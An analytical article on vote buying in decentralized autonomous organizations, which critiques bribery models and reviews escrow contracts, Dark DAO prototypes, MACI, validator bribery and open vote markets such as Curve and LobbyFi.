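The formula sets the bribe equal to a holder's whole loss, as if every voter were certain to decide the result. It therefore gives the same price per token in both DAOs and does not support the claim that small holders are cheaper to bribe. That claim depends on pivotality, the chance that a holder's vote decides the result, which the formula leaves out. If each holder in the dispersed DAO expects the other 999 to split about evenly, this chance is about 2.5%, so a holder with $1,000 at stake will sell for about $25. The whale always decides the result and will not sell for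 less than $600,000.

The buyer in the dispersed DAO saves about $587,000 but has to deal with 500 more people. Dispersal therefore makes bribery more expensive only if reaching and paying each of them costs more than about $1,170. Scruples also add more to the price when there are more sellers. If taking a bribe caused each person $100 worth of discomfort, bribing the dispersed DAO would cost another $50,100 and bribing the whale DAO another $100. The total for the dispersed DAO would still be only about a tenth of the whale's price.

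### Testing the theorems

Theorem 3.7, which claims that bribery lowers entropy, has an exception. Suppose the owners of 80 tokens out of 100 never vote, and the owners of the other 20 support a proposal. A buyer pays the owners of 31 idle tokens to vote yes, and the proposal passes with 51. The largest bloc shrinks from 80 tokens to 51, so entropy rises from 0.32 to 0.97. Austgen and colleagues saw that bribery can break up a large bloc, and excluded this case by assuming that every apathetic holder would take the bribe. But a buyer who needs 31 tokens has little reason to pay for 80. Even with that assumption, their proof shows only that entropy does not rise, not that it falls.

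Theorem 3.8 calculates how many more tokens a buyer needs for a majority by subtracting the largest bloc's tokens from half the total. In a DAO with 100 tokens, a buyer whose bloc has 40 needs more than 10 others, and a buyer whose bloc has 5 needs more than 45. This works if the buyer belongs to the largest bloc, but in many DAOs the largest bloc consists of people who do not vote. If they hold 80 tokens, the formula gives 50 − 80 = −30, as if the buyer had already won, even though idle tokens cast no votes until someone persuades their owners to use them.

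The more serious problem is in Theorem 3.9, whose proof divides the tokens the buyer needs by the size of the largest bloc. That is exact, apart from rounding, only if all the blocs are the same size. Suppose 20 people have 5 tokens each, and a change in their preferences regroups them:

| Blocs | Entropy | Number needed by the formula | Number actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 35 and 30 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 2 |
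| 40 and twelve of 5 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 4 |

The DAO with three similar blocs takes half as many bribes to control as the other DAO, although it has the higher entropy and so should take more according to the theorem. Two of its blocs have 35 tokens each, and their combined 70 tokens are a majority, so the buyer needs only two bribes. In the other DAO, the bloc of 40 and two small blocs have exactly 50 tokens, which is not more than half, so the buyer needs a third small bloc, or four bribes in total.

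The proof also treats a bloc as one player, although a bloc is a set of people who want the same things and may never have met. If none of the 20 holders already supports the proposal and the buyer must pay them individually, she needs 11 of them under either grouping, even though the entropy differs.

A weaker result still holds. Because no bloc has more than B tokens, the buyer always needs more than qT ÷ B blocs, and qT ÷ B equals q × 2 raised to the power of the entropy. If no bloc has more than 5% of the tokens, for example, she needs at least 11. An outside buyer must therefore win over many blocs when entropy is high, though she may also need many when it is low.

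Fábrega and colleagues repeated the original claim as Theorem A.7 of their 2025 conference paper. They did not include a proof, and referred readers to a longer version for some of their proofs. The counterexample applies to this version too, because they changed how blocs form but kept the claimed link between entropy and the number of players.

The Nakamoto coefficient, usually defined as the smallest number of accounts that together hold a majority, is a more direct guide than entropy to how many people a buyer needs. Fábrega and colleagues reported a coefficient of 28 for Uniswap and 20 for Optimism, although Optimism's average entropy was higher, at 0.99 against 0.74. The two measures use different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that entropy does not reliably rank DAOs by how many people a buyer must reach.

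### Whether a falling token price deters sellers

Unlike citizens, token holders have a financial reason to refuse a bribe, because a harmful decision lowers the price of their tokens, and this can restrain large holders. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (2026) models a whale and many small participants who trade tokens and vote with them. In this model, concentrated ownership slows the platform's growth, but the effect is weaker when the token is hard to sell or when participants have long-term incentives. Voting data from major DAOs agreed with these predictions. A hard-to-sell token plausibly weakens the effect because a whale who cannot sell quickly bears the consequences of its own votes.

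The prospect of a fall in the token's price does less to deter small holders from selling their votes, because their own votes rarely change the outcome. Buterin's example already includes this fall as the 100 points that each voter loses. A holder with 1,000 tokens in the dispersed DAO would lose $1,000 if the proposal passed, but would still be better off taking $30 for the vote.

Profit from a fall in the token's price can even pay for the bribes. Austgen and colleagues described a group that takes a short position in a token, votes together for something that will lower its price, closes the position at a profit and shares the money. In the dispersed DAO, a short position of 200,000 tokens would earn $200,000 from a $1 fall, about 16 times the cost of the votes. Borrowing that many tokens might be difficult or expensive, and heavy borrowing before a vote could alert other holders.

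Apathetic holders should sell their votes for even less, but people who ignore proposals may also ignore bribes. Austgen and colleagues assume that every apathetic holder accepts, which requires all of them to notice the bribe and bother to collect it.

### An experiment with students

One commenter on Buterin's post doubted that voters with doctorates in game theory would fall for the bribe. Another replied that only those voters would, because most people want to conform or expect to be punished for selling their votes. The second commenter argued that taking the bribe is rational even if nobody else does, and that most people find this hard to believe.

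*DAOs, Decentralized Governance, and Vote Buying. An Experimental Study* is the public summary of an experiment that Vanessa Villanueva Collao of the European University Institute designed to learn whether separating financial rights from voting rights makes small holders more active. Villanueva Collao's 2024 conference draft describes an experiment with 25 master's and doctoral students at the institute. For 20 days they belonged to an invented organization called DemoDAO, which had a website, a white paper and a chat channel. Each had one virtual coin and could vote in five polls on topics that real DAOs had considered.

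Villanueva Collao gave half the students a physical voting card and a separate card for their financial rights, and gave the other half a PDF that combined the two. Half also received detailed explanations in plain English, while the rest received brief ones. Every student had a ticket in a raffle for a €50 gift card, and in the last three polls some could transfer their vote to a "briber" in return for an extra ticket. Villanueva Collao expected the less informed students to sell more often, especially on technical questions.

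The draft reports no results, and its results section is a placeholder. The design also limits what any results could show. One of the polls had eight combinations of conditions, with about three students in each. Every student with physical cards also had separated rights, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. In the last two polls, only one of the information groups could take bribes, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of information from the effect of the offer.

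The experiment is also very different from the models. A ticket was worth €2 at the start. A student who was the only one to take an extra ticket would gain about €1.85, but if everybody took one, nobody's chances would improve. The students lost nothing if DemoDAO made a bad decision, so there was no harm to weigh against the bribe. Since everyone had one coin, the experiment could not compare large holders with small ones. Villanueva Collao also pointed out that members who feel excluded from governance may stay passive rather than sell their votes, which is a fair objection to models in which apathy always leads to a sale.

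### Quadratic voting under bribery

Quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper. Suppose one person has 10,000 tokens and 150 people have 100 each. Under one token, one vote, there are 25,000 votes, and a buyer who avoids the large holder needs 126 small holders for a majority. Under quadratic voting, the large holder has 100 votes and each small holder has 10, for a total of 1,600, so the buyer needs only 81 small holders. At $5 a person, the cost falls from $630 to $405.

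The buyer saves money only if the small holders don't raise their price. Quadratic voting increases each small holder's share of the votes from 0.4% to 0.625%. If they notice that they are more likely to decide the result and ask for proportionately more, the price rises to about $7.80, and 81 votes cost about $633. Austgen and colleagues concluded that quadratic voting helps a buyer in DAOs whose members take little interest in governance, but not in those whose members take it seriously.

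The proof of Theorem 3.10 assumes that the buyer bribes the small holders who gain influence, but a buyer who can choose may do better by bribing a whale. Suppose the person with 10,000 tokens is indifferent to the outcome and will sell for $100. Under one token, one vote, $100 buys 40% of the votes. Under quadratic voting, the whale has only 6.25%, so the buyer does best to spend the $100 on 20 small holders, who together have 12.5%. Quadratic voting makes bribery harder in this example, even though the theorem's condition holds. A delegate who owns few tokens but votes with many could be bribed cheaply in the same way.

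None of this matters much if one person can open many accounts. Bennett and colleagues worked out the best way to split tokens when each extra account has a cost c, measured in tokens, for transfers and voting. An account holding x tokens casts √x votes and uses up x + c tokens, so each token yields

√x ÷ (x + c)

votes. This is highest when x = c, at 1 ÷ (2√c). If each account costs one token, an attacker with 10,000 tokens does best by putting one token in each of 5,000 accounts, which gives 5,000 votes instead of 100. Doubling the cost reduces this only to about 3,500 votes.

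Bennett and colleagues then calculated what it would have cost to match all the votes cast on the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five DAOs. At Uniswap, the average was $302.6 million under one token, one vote. It was $74,900 under quadratic voting and $1,300 under a rule that makes voting power equal to the fourth root of the tokens, which reduces the weight of large holdings even more. Under quadratic voting, a single account with $74,900 worth of tokens would have had only 0.38% of the votes it needed.

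These figures assume that honest voters keep all their tokens in one account and that an attack does not bring out more voters. If honest holders also split their tokens, the attacker's advantage disappears, but so does the protection against whales. The paper studies people who acquire tokens rather than bribe holders, but its results are also relevant to bribery. An attacker who can match Uniswap's voters for $74,900 hardly needs to buy their votes, and holders who did sell their votes could split their tokens first to have more to sell.

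An identity check would stop holders from splitting their tokens, and FXStreet reported that Buterin has advocated using one to give each user a single vote. Even with a reliable check, bribery can defeat quadratic voting. In an example by Austgen and colleagues, a whale with 256 tokens would normally have 16 votes. The whale instead keeps 4 tokens and deposits 4 with each of 63 bribed people, and the 64 accounts cast 2 votes each, for a total of 128. The scheme relies on software that controls the bribed accounts and makes them vote as agreed and return the tokens.

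People may also sell their proof of identity. Bennett and colleagues concluded that identity checks work only if obtaining enough credentials costs more than the attacker would gain by winning. They recommended combining rules, for example by requiring a proposal to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote, or to win support from a minimum number of verified people. With the added token vote, an attacker who splits tokens across accounts still needs a full token majority.

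### Making voters pay for bad decisions

In *Votes as buy orders*, Buterin proposed making individuals responsible for how they vote. To vote yes with N tokens, a holder must also offer to buy N more at 80% of the price at the start of the vote. If the proposal passes, the offer stands for a week, and only people who voted no can accept it.

Suppose a token costs $10, and a proposal to empty the treasury would reduce its price to $2. Someone who takes a bribe and votes yes with 1,000 tokens must buy another 1,000 at $8 each if the proposal passes and opponents want to sell. The voter then loses $6,000 on the purchase, as well as $8,000 on the original tokens. The voter loses the $6,000 even if their vote was not decisive. If the proposal has an even chance of passing, a yes vote costs $3,000 on average, so a bribe of $25 is no longer enough.

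The penalty for voting yes is smaller when most people have sold their votes. If opponents can sell only the tokens they voted with, and 90% of tokens are used to vote yes, an average yes voter has to buy 111 tokens and loses about $670. But an opponent with 1,000 tokens can still sell them for $8 each instead of $2 and gain $6,000, which is a strong reason to refuse the bribe.

Commenters on the forum found several weaknesses:

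- A proposal that lowers the price by less than 20% escapes the penalty, since nobody wants to sell at $8 if the market price is $9. In the dispersed DAO, where the proposal lowers the price from $10 to $9, the buy orders would do nothing, although the holders would lose $1 million.
- Voters need spare money. Voting yes with 1,000 tokens at $10 means setting aside $8,000 for a week, which would discourage people in organizations where few vote already.
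- A buy order gives other people a free option, the right to sell at a fixed price if it suits them. In one version of Buterin's plan, people who vote no must also post buy orders, which yes voters can use if the proposal fails. Someone could then propose something absurd every week, such as giving North Korea control of the project, and collect these options from everybody who voted it down. If the others grew tired of posting orders, the proposal might pass.

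Buterin accepted that the last problem affects futarchy, a system of government by betting markets that he had borrowed from. When a proposal has almost no chance of passing, nobody has a reason to commit money against it. He suggested easing the requirement for people who vote against a proposal, charging proposers 1% of the funds they ask for, or using a betting market to filter out hopeless proposals.

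Another commenter suggested setting the purchase price above the market price and making yes voters buy whenever their side wins. Attackers would then lose money on the purchase even if they did little harm, but so would supporters of good proposals, unless the token's price rose enough to make up the difference.

Another suggestion was to write a constitution that bans vote buying, and to let holders vote to confiscate the tokens of anyone who breaks it. The constitution would also forbid exchanges to vote with their customers' deposits. Holders on the losing side of an enforcement vote would lose tokens too, to give everyone a reason to take part. Other commenters replied that an attacker could exploit this by threatening to confiscate the tokens of everyone who voted the other way. If enough holders believed that the attacker would win, they would vote with the attacker to protect themselves,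 and the attacker would not have to pay them.

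## Working tools for buying votes without trust

Models of bribery usually assume that a buyer can reach token holders, check how they vote and pay them as promised. In elections, brokers do this work, slowly and in front of many witnesses. Since 2018, researchers have written software that can do it instead, so the buyer and seller do not have to trust each other or a middleman.

### Escrow contracts

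The simplest tool is a smart contract that holds the seller's coins until the vote is over. In 2018, Hacking Distributed published working code for one that targeted CarbonVote, a polling system on Ethereum. People voted by sending a transaction to a "yes" or "no" address, and the system then added up how much ether, Ethereum's own currency, the accounts on each side held.

Buyers pay bribes into a pool inside the contract. A holder sends ether to the contract and receives one VOTECOIN token for each ether. At the end of the poll, the contract votes yes with all the ether it holds. The holder can then exchange the VOTECOINs for the original ether and a share of the pool. If buyers put in 100 ether and holders lock up 10,000, someone who locks up 50 gets back 50.5.

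The contract casts the vote and already holds the buyer's money, so sellers cannot cheat and buyers cannot withhold payment. Any number of sellers can use the same contract, and several buyers can pool their money in it without trusting one another. A holder who needs cash before the poll closes can sell the VOTECOINs to someone who doesn't care about the result and is willing to wait for the refund.

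Small details of a voting system can make buying votes even easier. In an Ethereum poll on EIP-999, the creator of a smart contract could vote with all the money in it. A buyer could have created wallet contracts for sellers to keep their coins in during the poll, and voted with those coins without ever being able to spend them.

All of this happens in public, which is a drawback for the buyer because opponents can rally voters on the other side or try to block the contract. Feichtinger and colleagues noted that the blockchain also records what happens in the public vote-rental pools that opened later, so these have the same weakness. Hacking Distributed sketched a more private arrangement, in which the buyer and seller jointly create an account that neither controls alone. They sign the yes vote and the refund before the seller moves coins in. Until the refund, the seller cannot use the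 coins unless the buyer cooperates.

### Keys that work only in agreed ways

Selling a vote but keeping the tokens is awkward because a private key gives complete control of an account. A seller who hands the key to a buyer may lose the tokens, and one who keeps a copy can collect the bribe and then change the vote.

Special hardware can let people buy and sell votes without trusting each other. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program so that even the machine's owner cannot read its data or alter what it does. The chip can also prove to someone on another computer which program it is running, through remote attestation. Publishers use this kind of hardware to stop customers from copying rented films.

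Hacking Distributed described a scheme in which the seller installs a wallet program, supplied by the buyer, that runs in the sealed part of a chip. The program works like an ordinary wallet, except that it votes as the buyer wants. Attestation proves to the buyer that the seller is running this wallet, and proves to the seller that the buyer's program will pay and that the wallet cannot steal the seller's coins.

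The general technique is key encumbrance. Software in a trusted execution environment creates a private key that no person sees, and it signs messages with that key only under agreed rules. The rules might let Alice spend her tokens whenever she likes but give only Bob the right to sign her vote on one proposal. Alice has no copy of the key, so she cannot break the agreement, and Bob cannot take her tokens.

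### What defines a Dark DAO

In 2018 Hacking Distributed used the name Dark DAO for a decentralized cartel that secretly buys votes on a blockchain. A network of sealed programs would sign up sellers until it controlled enough votes to act. If it fell short, it could refund everyone without outsiders learning that it had existed. Operators who expected to lose a vote could also run a Dark DAO in their opponent's favor to discredit the vote.

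Austgen and colleagues broadened the definition in 2023 to cover schemes that corrupt any system of credentials, including one that gives each verified person a single vote. They defined a Dark DAO by three properties:

- **Opacity.** Nobody looking at the blockchain can tell the accounts that take part from those that do not, or count them.
- **Fair exchange.** The seller receives the bribe if and only if the buyer gets the agreed use of the seller's vote.
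- **Bounded scope.** The seller gives up only that vote and any agreed costs, and can otherwise use the account freely.

An escrow contract provides fair exchange but not the other two, since it locks up the seller's coins in full public view.

### The 2023 prototypes

Hacking Distributed noted that its design could run only if Intel licensed the software for its chips, which Intel was unlikely to do for a vote-buying program. By 2023 a blockchain called Oasis Sapphire had removed the need for such a license. It runs smart contracts inside trusted execution environments, so a contract can keep a private key secret, whereas on an ordinary blockchain every computer in the network would see the key. Austgen and colleagues built two Dark DAOs on Sapphire, both aimed at DAOs on Ethereum, without needing special knowledge of the hardware.

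The basic version buys votes on Snapshot, an off-chain platform where DAO members vote by signing messages. The seller creates an encumbered account through a contract on Sapphire, moves governance tokens into it on Ethereum, and accepts a rule that the account cannot sign Snapshot votes directly. For each proposal, the seller can either unlock the right to vote or irrevocably assign it to the Dark DAO. The buyer has the contract sign the votes and sends them to Snapshot, and the seller claims the bribe on Sapphire. Snapshot lets people change their votes until voting ends, so seeing a yes vote would not be enough to protect the buyer.

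On Snapshot, a dishonest seller cannot sign a "no" vote before accepting the rule and submit it later, because each ballot contains a code computed from the proposal's exact text and creation time, which the seller could not predict. This protection requires sellers to accept the rule before the proposal exists. Holders also cannot encumber their existing accounts, because they have already seen the keys, so they have to move their tokens to new ones. They have to do this before the proposal exists too, since Snapshot usually fixes voting power when a proposal is created. A buyer who learns of an important proposal after its creation is therefore too late to recruit ordinary holders for it, and has to rely on sellers who joined earlier.

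The second version, Dark DAO Lite, deals with this by keeping a permanent pool of votes for sale. A holder deposits governance tokens in an encumbered account and receives the same number of DD tokens, which trade on ordinary exchanges. When someone publishes a proposal, buyers bid for the right to cast all the pool's votes. Whoever holds a DD token can exchange it for a governance token and a share of the winning bids. If the pool has 100,000 tokens and the winning bid is $5,000, each DD token earns 5 cents.

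DD tokens are as easy to own as the originals, and people who never vote lose nothing by switching to them. Austgen and colleagues expected traders to convert the originals and sell the DD tokens. Much like investors who lend shares over a record date, the holders do not choose who buys their votes or for what purpose.

| | Basic Dark DAO | Dark DAO Lite |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller does | Moves tokens to an encumbered account and accepts a bribe for each proposal | Deposits tokens for DD tokens, or buys DD tokens on an exchange |
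| What the buyer pays for | Individual votes | Every vote in the pool |
| What stays hidden | Which accounts take part, and how many votes they have sold | Which accounts hold the deposits, though withdrawals can reveal them |
| What anyone can see | The bribes on offer | The number of DD tokens, and so the size of the pool |
| Fees to join, October 2023 | About $0.002, plus the cost of moving tokens on Ethereum | About $4.16 |
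| Fees per proposal | About $0.0013 for the seller | Less than a tenth of a cent to start an auction and bid |

These fees support the claim that the tools cost almost nothing to use. Moving tokens on Ethereum cost about $1.42 at the time, far more than the seller's total fees on Sapphire. Setting up the Lite version cost about $43, and withdrawing from it cost about $3.63.

### How well the schemes hide and protect people

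The opacity is incomplete because an investigator who poses as a buyer submits the votes herself, so she can learn which accounts sold them to her. Austgen and colleagues did not think this would help a DAO much. She would have to pay for every account she uncovered, which would subsidize the scheme, and the sellers could move their tokens to new accounts.

The Lite version leaks more information because each withdrawal pays out tokens from someone's deposit, which reveals one of the pool's accounts. If the contract paid out the most recent deposit first, an investigator could deposit a token, wait for someone else to deposit one, and then withdraw that person's token and learn which account had held it. By repeating this, she could map the pool. The prototype pays out the oldest deposits first, and a lockup period would force the investigator to commit more tokens, but Austgen and colleagues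 left a full solution to future research.

They also assumed that the hardware works perfectly. Sapphire makes the sender and recipient of every transaction public, and it stores data outside the sealed hardware, where access patterns can reveal information. Researchers had already found ways to extract secrets from Intel's sealed environments. Sellers would have the most to lose from such a break, because a thief with their keys could take all their tokens. If a token is worth $10 and the bribe is 2.5 cents, the seller earns 0.25%, so a 1-in-400 chance of losing the tokens to a hardware flaw or software bug would cancel out the bribe. When votes are cheap, this risk may deter sellers more than the fees or the harm to the DAO.

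A working Dark DAO would also make some of the theoretical bribes easier to carry out. Austgen and colleagues gave the example of Dal Bó's decisive-vote bribe, which costs almost nothing but requires the buyer to coordinate many voters. The flat bribes that Louis-Sidois and Musolff modeled work only if sellers know that the buyer has approached a large majority, which seems incompatible with secrecy. But a Dark DAO could prove selected facts about itself, such as that holders of at least 10% of the tokens had joined, while hiding who they were. Such a proof could damage trust in a vote even if the Dark DAO had bought too few votes to change the result.

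Austgen and colleagues thought it safe to publish their code in 2023 because Dark DAOs were not yet a threat. Whales were already in control, so a buyer had little need for a secret market with thousands of small sellers. A year later, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO, though a successful one would be hard to detect.

The technique has since spread beyond voting. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a general wallet platform that undermines the usual assumption that a single person or organization holds an account's private key.

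### Why older voting cryptography does not help

Cryptographers studied vote buying in electronic elections before blockchains existed. Benaloh and Tuinstra proposed receipt-freeness, which requires that a voting system give voters nothing they could use to prove how they voted. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed a stricter requirement, coercion resistance, which also covers buyers who tell voters to abstain or demand their voting credentials.

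In the protocol by Juels and colleagues, each voter receives a secret credential and can make fake ones that look just like it. A voter who has sold her vote gives the buyer a fake. The buyer votes with it, the count discards that vote, and the voter uses her real credential in private. The buyer cannot tell whether the vote counted.

This works only if the voter knows the real credential and the buyer did not see her receive it, so the protocol depends on trusted key generation. On a permissionless blockchain, a seller can create her key inside the buyer's software. The software then holds the real key, so she cannot deceive the buyer with a fake one. Hiding the votes would not change this, because the buyer's software casts the vote and does not need to inspect it afterward. Austgen and colleagues concluded that Dark DAOs effectively break existing coercion-resistant systems, none of which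 were designed to account for key encumbrance.

Identity checks do not automatically solve the problem either, because users who create the keys they link to their verified identities can encumber those keys too. Hacking Distributed noted that a system could let people cancel a key in person, which would undo the deal. But a buyer could require a deposit that the seller would forfeit by cancelling.

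### Proving that a voter has the key

A DAO could refuse votes from anyone who cannot prove that they can access their whole private key. Austgen and colleagues recommended this as a possible defense, based on complete knowledge, an idea that several of them developed with Buterin and others in 2023. A voter who can see the whole key can copy it, so a Dark DAO has no guarantee that the seller won't use the copy to sign a different vote.

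An ordinary cryptographic proof that someone "knows" a key does not show that any one person has it. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that a sealed chip can produce such a proof although nobody has seen the key, and so can several people who each have only a piece of it. Complete-knowledge proofs therefore make the voter compute a huge number of hashes (short fingerprints of data). Sealed chips can compute only a fraction of them, so an ordinary machine has to compute the rest, and the data that passes through that machine is enough to reconstruct the key.

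The work is also hard for honest voters, so earlier designs suggested using outdated Bitcoin-mining machines. *SPoCK* reduces the number of hashes by making the prover compute them one after another. This especially hinders groups that share a key, because they must exchange messages at every step. A variant that needs a lot of memory gives better protection against sealed chips. The method could eventually let voters use ordinary computers.

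Hacking Distributed claimed in 2018 that voting without identity checks "requires trusted hardware", because only such hardware could show that voters had seen their own keys. The hash-based proofs weaken that claim, since they depend on how much sealed chips can compute and do not require voters to own such a chip.

Complete knowledge stops the buyer from controlling the key, but a holder who knows the key can still vote yes in public and collect payment from an ordinary contract. It also does not work for smart contracts that hold tokens, because they have no private key. A DAO would have to either exclude these contracts, including the shared accounts that many organizations use, or let buyers keep using escrow contracts. Proving knowledge of a key also adds a step for voters in organizations where few people vote.

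### MACI and its coordinator

*Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI), which Buterin proposed in 2019, is designed to stop sellers from proving how they voted. Registered voters post encrypted messages on the blockchain, and only a coordinator can decrypt them. A message can cast a vote or replace the voter's key. After voting ends, the coordinator processes the messages in order and publishes the result. According to *Anonymization in MACI*, the coordinator also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the messages were processed correctly without revealing them.

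Suppose Alice secretly replaces her key and then sends a yes vote signed with the old key while the buyer watches. The coordinator ignores the vote because the signature is no longer valid. The buyer sees only encrypted messages on the blockchain and cannot tell whether the vote counts, so he has no reason to pay much for it.

But the coordinator sees every vote and could confirm to a buyer which sellers had kept their word. WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues specified a working version in *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*. They state that a dishonest coordinator cannot block votes or falsify the result, but that resistance to collusion depends on the coordinator's honesty. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposed a way for voters to swap their keys for new ones that the coordinator cannot link to them. This protects their privacy from a dishonest coordinator, but the defense against vote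 buying still depends on the coordinator.

If a committee shares the coordinator's job, a buyer has to corrupt several people. Buterin has suggested that indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of cryptography that hides how a program works while letting anyone run it, could one day replace such committees. The technique is still impractical, according to the news report *Vitalik Buterin says obfuscation could unlock private onchain crypto voting*.

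MACI also assumes an identity system in which each member controls one key, and key encumbrance violates that assumption. If the buyer's software controls Alice's key, it can withhold the signature needed to replace that key, so the vote she sold will stand. A DAO would plausibly need both MACI, which lets voters cheat a buyer by changing keys, and complete knowledge, which helps ensure that they can. Even then, the published totals may reveal how the largest holders voted.

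### Paying miners and validators

A blockchain's consensus, the process by which its computers agree on the latest version of the ledger, is also a weighted vote. The weight is miners' computing power on Bitcoin and, on Ethereum, the ether that participants called validators have deposited, or staked. Researchers have studied bribes to miners since 2016, but many of those schemes were harder to run because they needed a contract on one blockchain to pay miners on another.

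*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents three contracts that run on Ethereum and bribe its validators. One pays them to vote for the buyer's version of the ledger. Every 12 seconds, one validator may propose a block of transactions, and 1/32 of all validators vote on which block is the latest. Suppose an honest validator publishes a block full of profitable trades, and the buyer is due to propose the next two blocks. She bribes validators to ignore the honest block and vote for hers. The contract checks their signatures and pays them. If she has 20% of the stake, the attack succeeds when about 42% of the other validators sell their votes.

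The attack costs under 0.09 ether, or about $334. The buyer only has to beat the tiny reward validators earn for each vote, because taking the bribe breaks no rule that would cost them their deposits. The $334 figure covers votes in one 12-second slot and the attack buys votes in two, but doubling the price would still leave it under $700. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues argue that the total amount staked, about $115 billion, which people often treat as the cost of attacking Ethereum, applies only to long-term takeovers. The buyer must be due to propose two blocks in a row, which someone with 20% of the stake can expect for about 4% of pairs of blocks.

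Their other contracts cost much more or do less. One auctions off the small influence that some validators have over the random numbers that select future proposers. Another pays validators to leave, so that the buyer's share of the stake grows. Lido, the largest staking service, held 23.9% of the stake, and raising that share to 33% would require about 318,000 validators to exit. Each would want about 9.23 ether to replace its lost rewards, or roughly $41,000 in September 2025, for a total of about $13 billion. The estimate ignores what a departing validator could earn with the 32 ether it gets back. Some might take the bribe and rejoin from a new account, so Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggested spreading the payment over time and stopping it if the returned ether moves.

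These calculations assume that a certain share of validators will take any profitable bribe. No experiment tested this, and a large staking service might not risk its reputation and customers for a few cents a vote. The contracts are also public, though Soóki-Tóth and colleagues thought zero-knowledge proofs could hide the sellers. Ethereum upgrades in 2024 and 2025 made bribery easier by letting contracts check thousands of validators' signatures cheaply. The team's proposed defenses included higher rewards for honest voting, payments to people who expose bribery, and a design that makes each block final almost immediately, leaving a buyer no time to replace it.

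## Prices and outcomes in open vote markets

Some people sell votes openly on websites that list the prices. The sites' records show what buyers paid and whether they got the result they wanted, information that models and prototypes cannot provide. The best-known trade is in votes on how to divide a subsidy. It developed around Curve, an Ethereum exchange that specializes in tokens of similar value, such as different digital dollars.

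### Curve and the trade in subsidy votes

Curve's customers trade against pools of tokens that other people have deposited. To attract deposits, Curve continually gives depositors newly issued CRV, its governance token. Each pool's share of the new CRV equals its share of the votes. CRV holders get votes by locking their tokens for up to four years. A token locked for four years starts with four times the votes of a token locked for one year, and the votes shrink as the end of the lock approaches.

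Projects pay for these votes because the subsidy is worth money to them. A company that issues a digital dollar wants a large Curve pool so that people can exchange its coin without moving the price. Suppose Curve gives out $1 million of CRV a week and holders cast 500 million votes, so that each vote directs a fifth of a cent. A company that buys 5 million votes for $7,000 directs $10,000 of CRV to its depositors, and saves $3,000 compared with paying them itself. It has no reason to pay more than a fifth of a cent per vote, and competition from other projects pushes the price toward that limit.

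Curve's pools share the subsidy in proportion to votes, so each vote directs some of it. The price of a vote therefore does not fall as it does in the models, where bribery is cheap because each voter is unlikely to be pivotal. In the example, someone with 1,000 votes directs $2 a week whatever everyone else does, and can hope to sell those votes for close to that.

Convex, a service built on Curve, collects votes in bulk by taking CRV from holders, locking it permanently and giving them a tradable token in return. People who lock Convex's own token, CVX, decide how Convex votes. On Votium, a marketplace for those decisions, projects offer payments to CVX holders who back a particular pool, and the holders share the money in proportion to their votes.

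Hidden Hand runs a similar marketplace for other exchanges, including Balancer. Colebrander and Nave, two analysts at DL News, reported in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* (2025) that Hidden Hand had handled more than $35 million in payments for 19 partner projects. Buyers can offer a fixed sum per vote or set a ceiling on the total. Holders who don't want to compare offers can assign their votes to Hidden Hand, which casts them wherever the payment is highest. It keeps 4% of the rewards that holders claim, which would be about $1.4 million if they claimed the full $35 million.

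These payments, which traders openly call "bribes", have become an ordinary source of income for token holders. One reason is that the vote only decides how a subsidy is divided among pools. Curve issues the same amount of CRV whichever pool wins, and the vote cannot empty the treasury or change the exchange's code. Usually the worst outcome is that new tokens go to a pool that does little for Curve. In effect, projects bid for a share of the subsidy by paying voters.

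Colebrander and Nave pointed out, however, that the arrangement favors projects with large treasuries and encourages people to vote for whoever pays most. They also thought that Hidden Hand could extend its system to general proposals with little extra work. The Curve market shows that long lockups do not stop people from selling votes. Someone who has locked CRV for four years has a strong interest in Curve's future, but each vote affects that future only slightly, and the payment arrives right away.

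### Paying for one decision at Tribe DAO

Two organizations used similar payments in 2022 to change a decision about a treasury. Tribe DAO formed in late 2021 when Fei, which issued a digital dollar, merged with Rari Capital, which ran lending pools. In April 2022 an attacker took $80 million from Rari's pools. Tribe's members voted to repay everyone who had lost money. The core team, citing legal risks, then called a new vote, which narrowly reversed the decision.

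Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, which had together lost about $21 million, publicly offered Tribe's token holders roughly 10 cents per token to delegate their votes in favor of repayment. They pledged more than $9 million in all. In September 2022 Tribe passed a proposal to repay the victims in full, and soon afterward it began to close down.

Colebrander and Nave presented this as possibly altruistic vote buying, since the buyers argued that a DAO should keep its promises. But the buyers also stood to recover about $21 million for $9 million. Repayment had already won one vote without any bribes, so it is hard to tell how much the payments affected the result. Many people thought repaying the victims was right, and the campaign attracted less criticism than a bribe to loot the treasury would have. The mechanism was the same, since holders were paid according to which side they supported.

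### How LobbyFi works

LobbyFi turned payments for governance votes into a regular service. It operates on several networks, but its best-documented sales were at Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum whose governance token is ARB. Holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi and can withdraw the delegation at any time. LobbyFi combines the votes into one bloc, sells the use of it proposal by proposal, and passes income to the holders.

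A buyer can pay a fixed price in ether and take LobbyFi's whole bloc of votes at once. Alternatively, people can bid in an auction that has a separate pool of money for each option on the ballot. The option with the largest pool gets all the votes if that pool reaches at least 10% of the fixed price. If no pool does, LobbyFi casts the bloc as an abstention, which still counts toward the quorum.

The LobbyFi team chooses which proposals to sell votes on and sets the prices. If it judges a proposal harmful, it refuses to sell votes and votes against it. The team told Colebrander and Nave that it generally charges 1% of the expected gain when someone stands to gain money from a proposal. For other proposals, it tries to charge less than it would cost to get votes in other ways, such as borrowing tokens. Buyers and sellers therefore rely on a small team's judgment, unlike the participants in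 a Dark DAO.

LobbyFi also lets buyers get around the snapshot block, because it already holds its delegated votes when the snapshot is taken and can sell their use later. A delegate who posts as Hawheik objected to this in the forum debate on vote sales, arguing that Arbitrum should let either everyone or no one add votes during a ballot.

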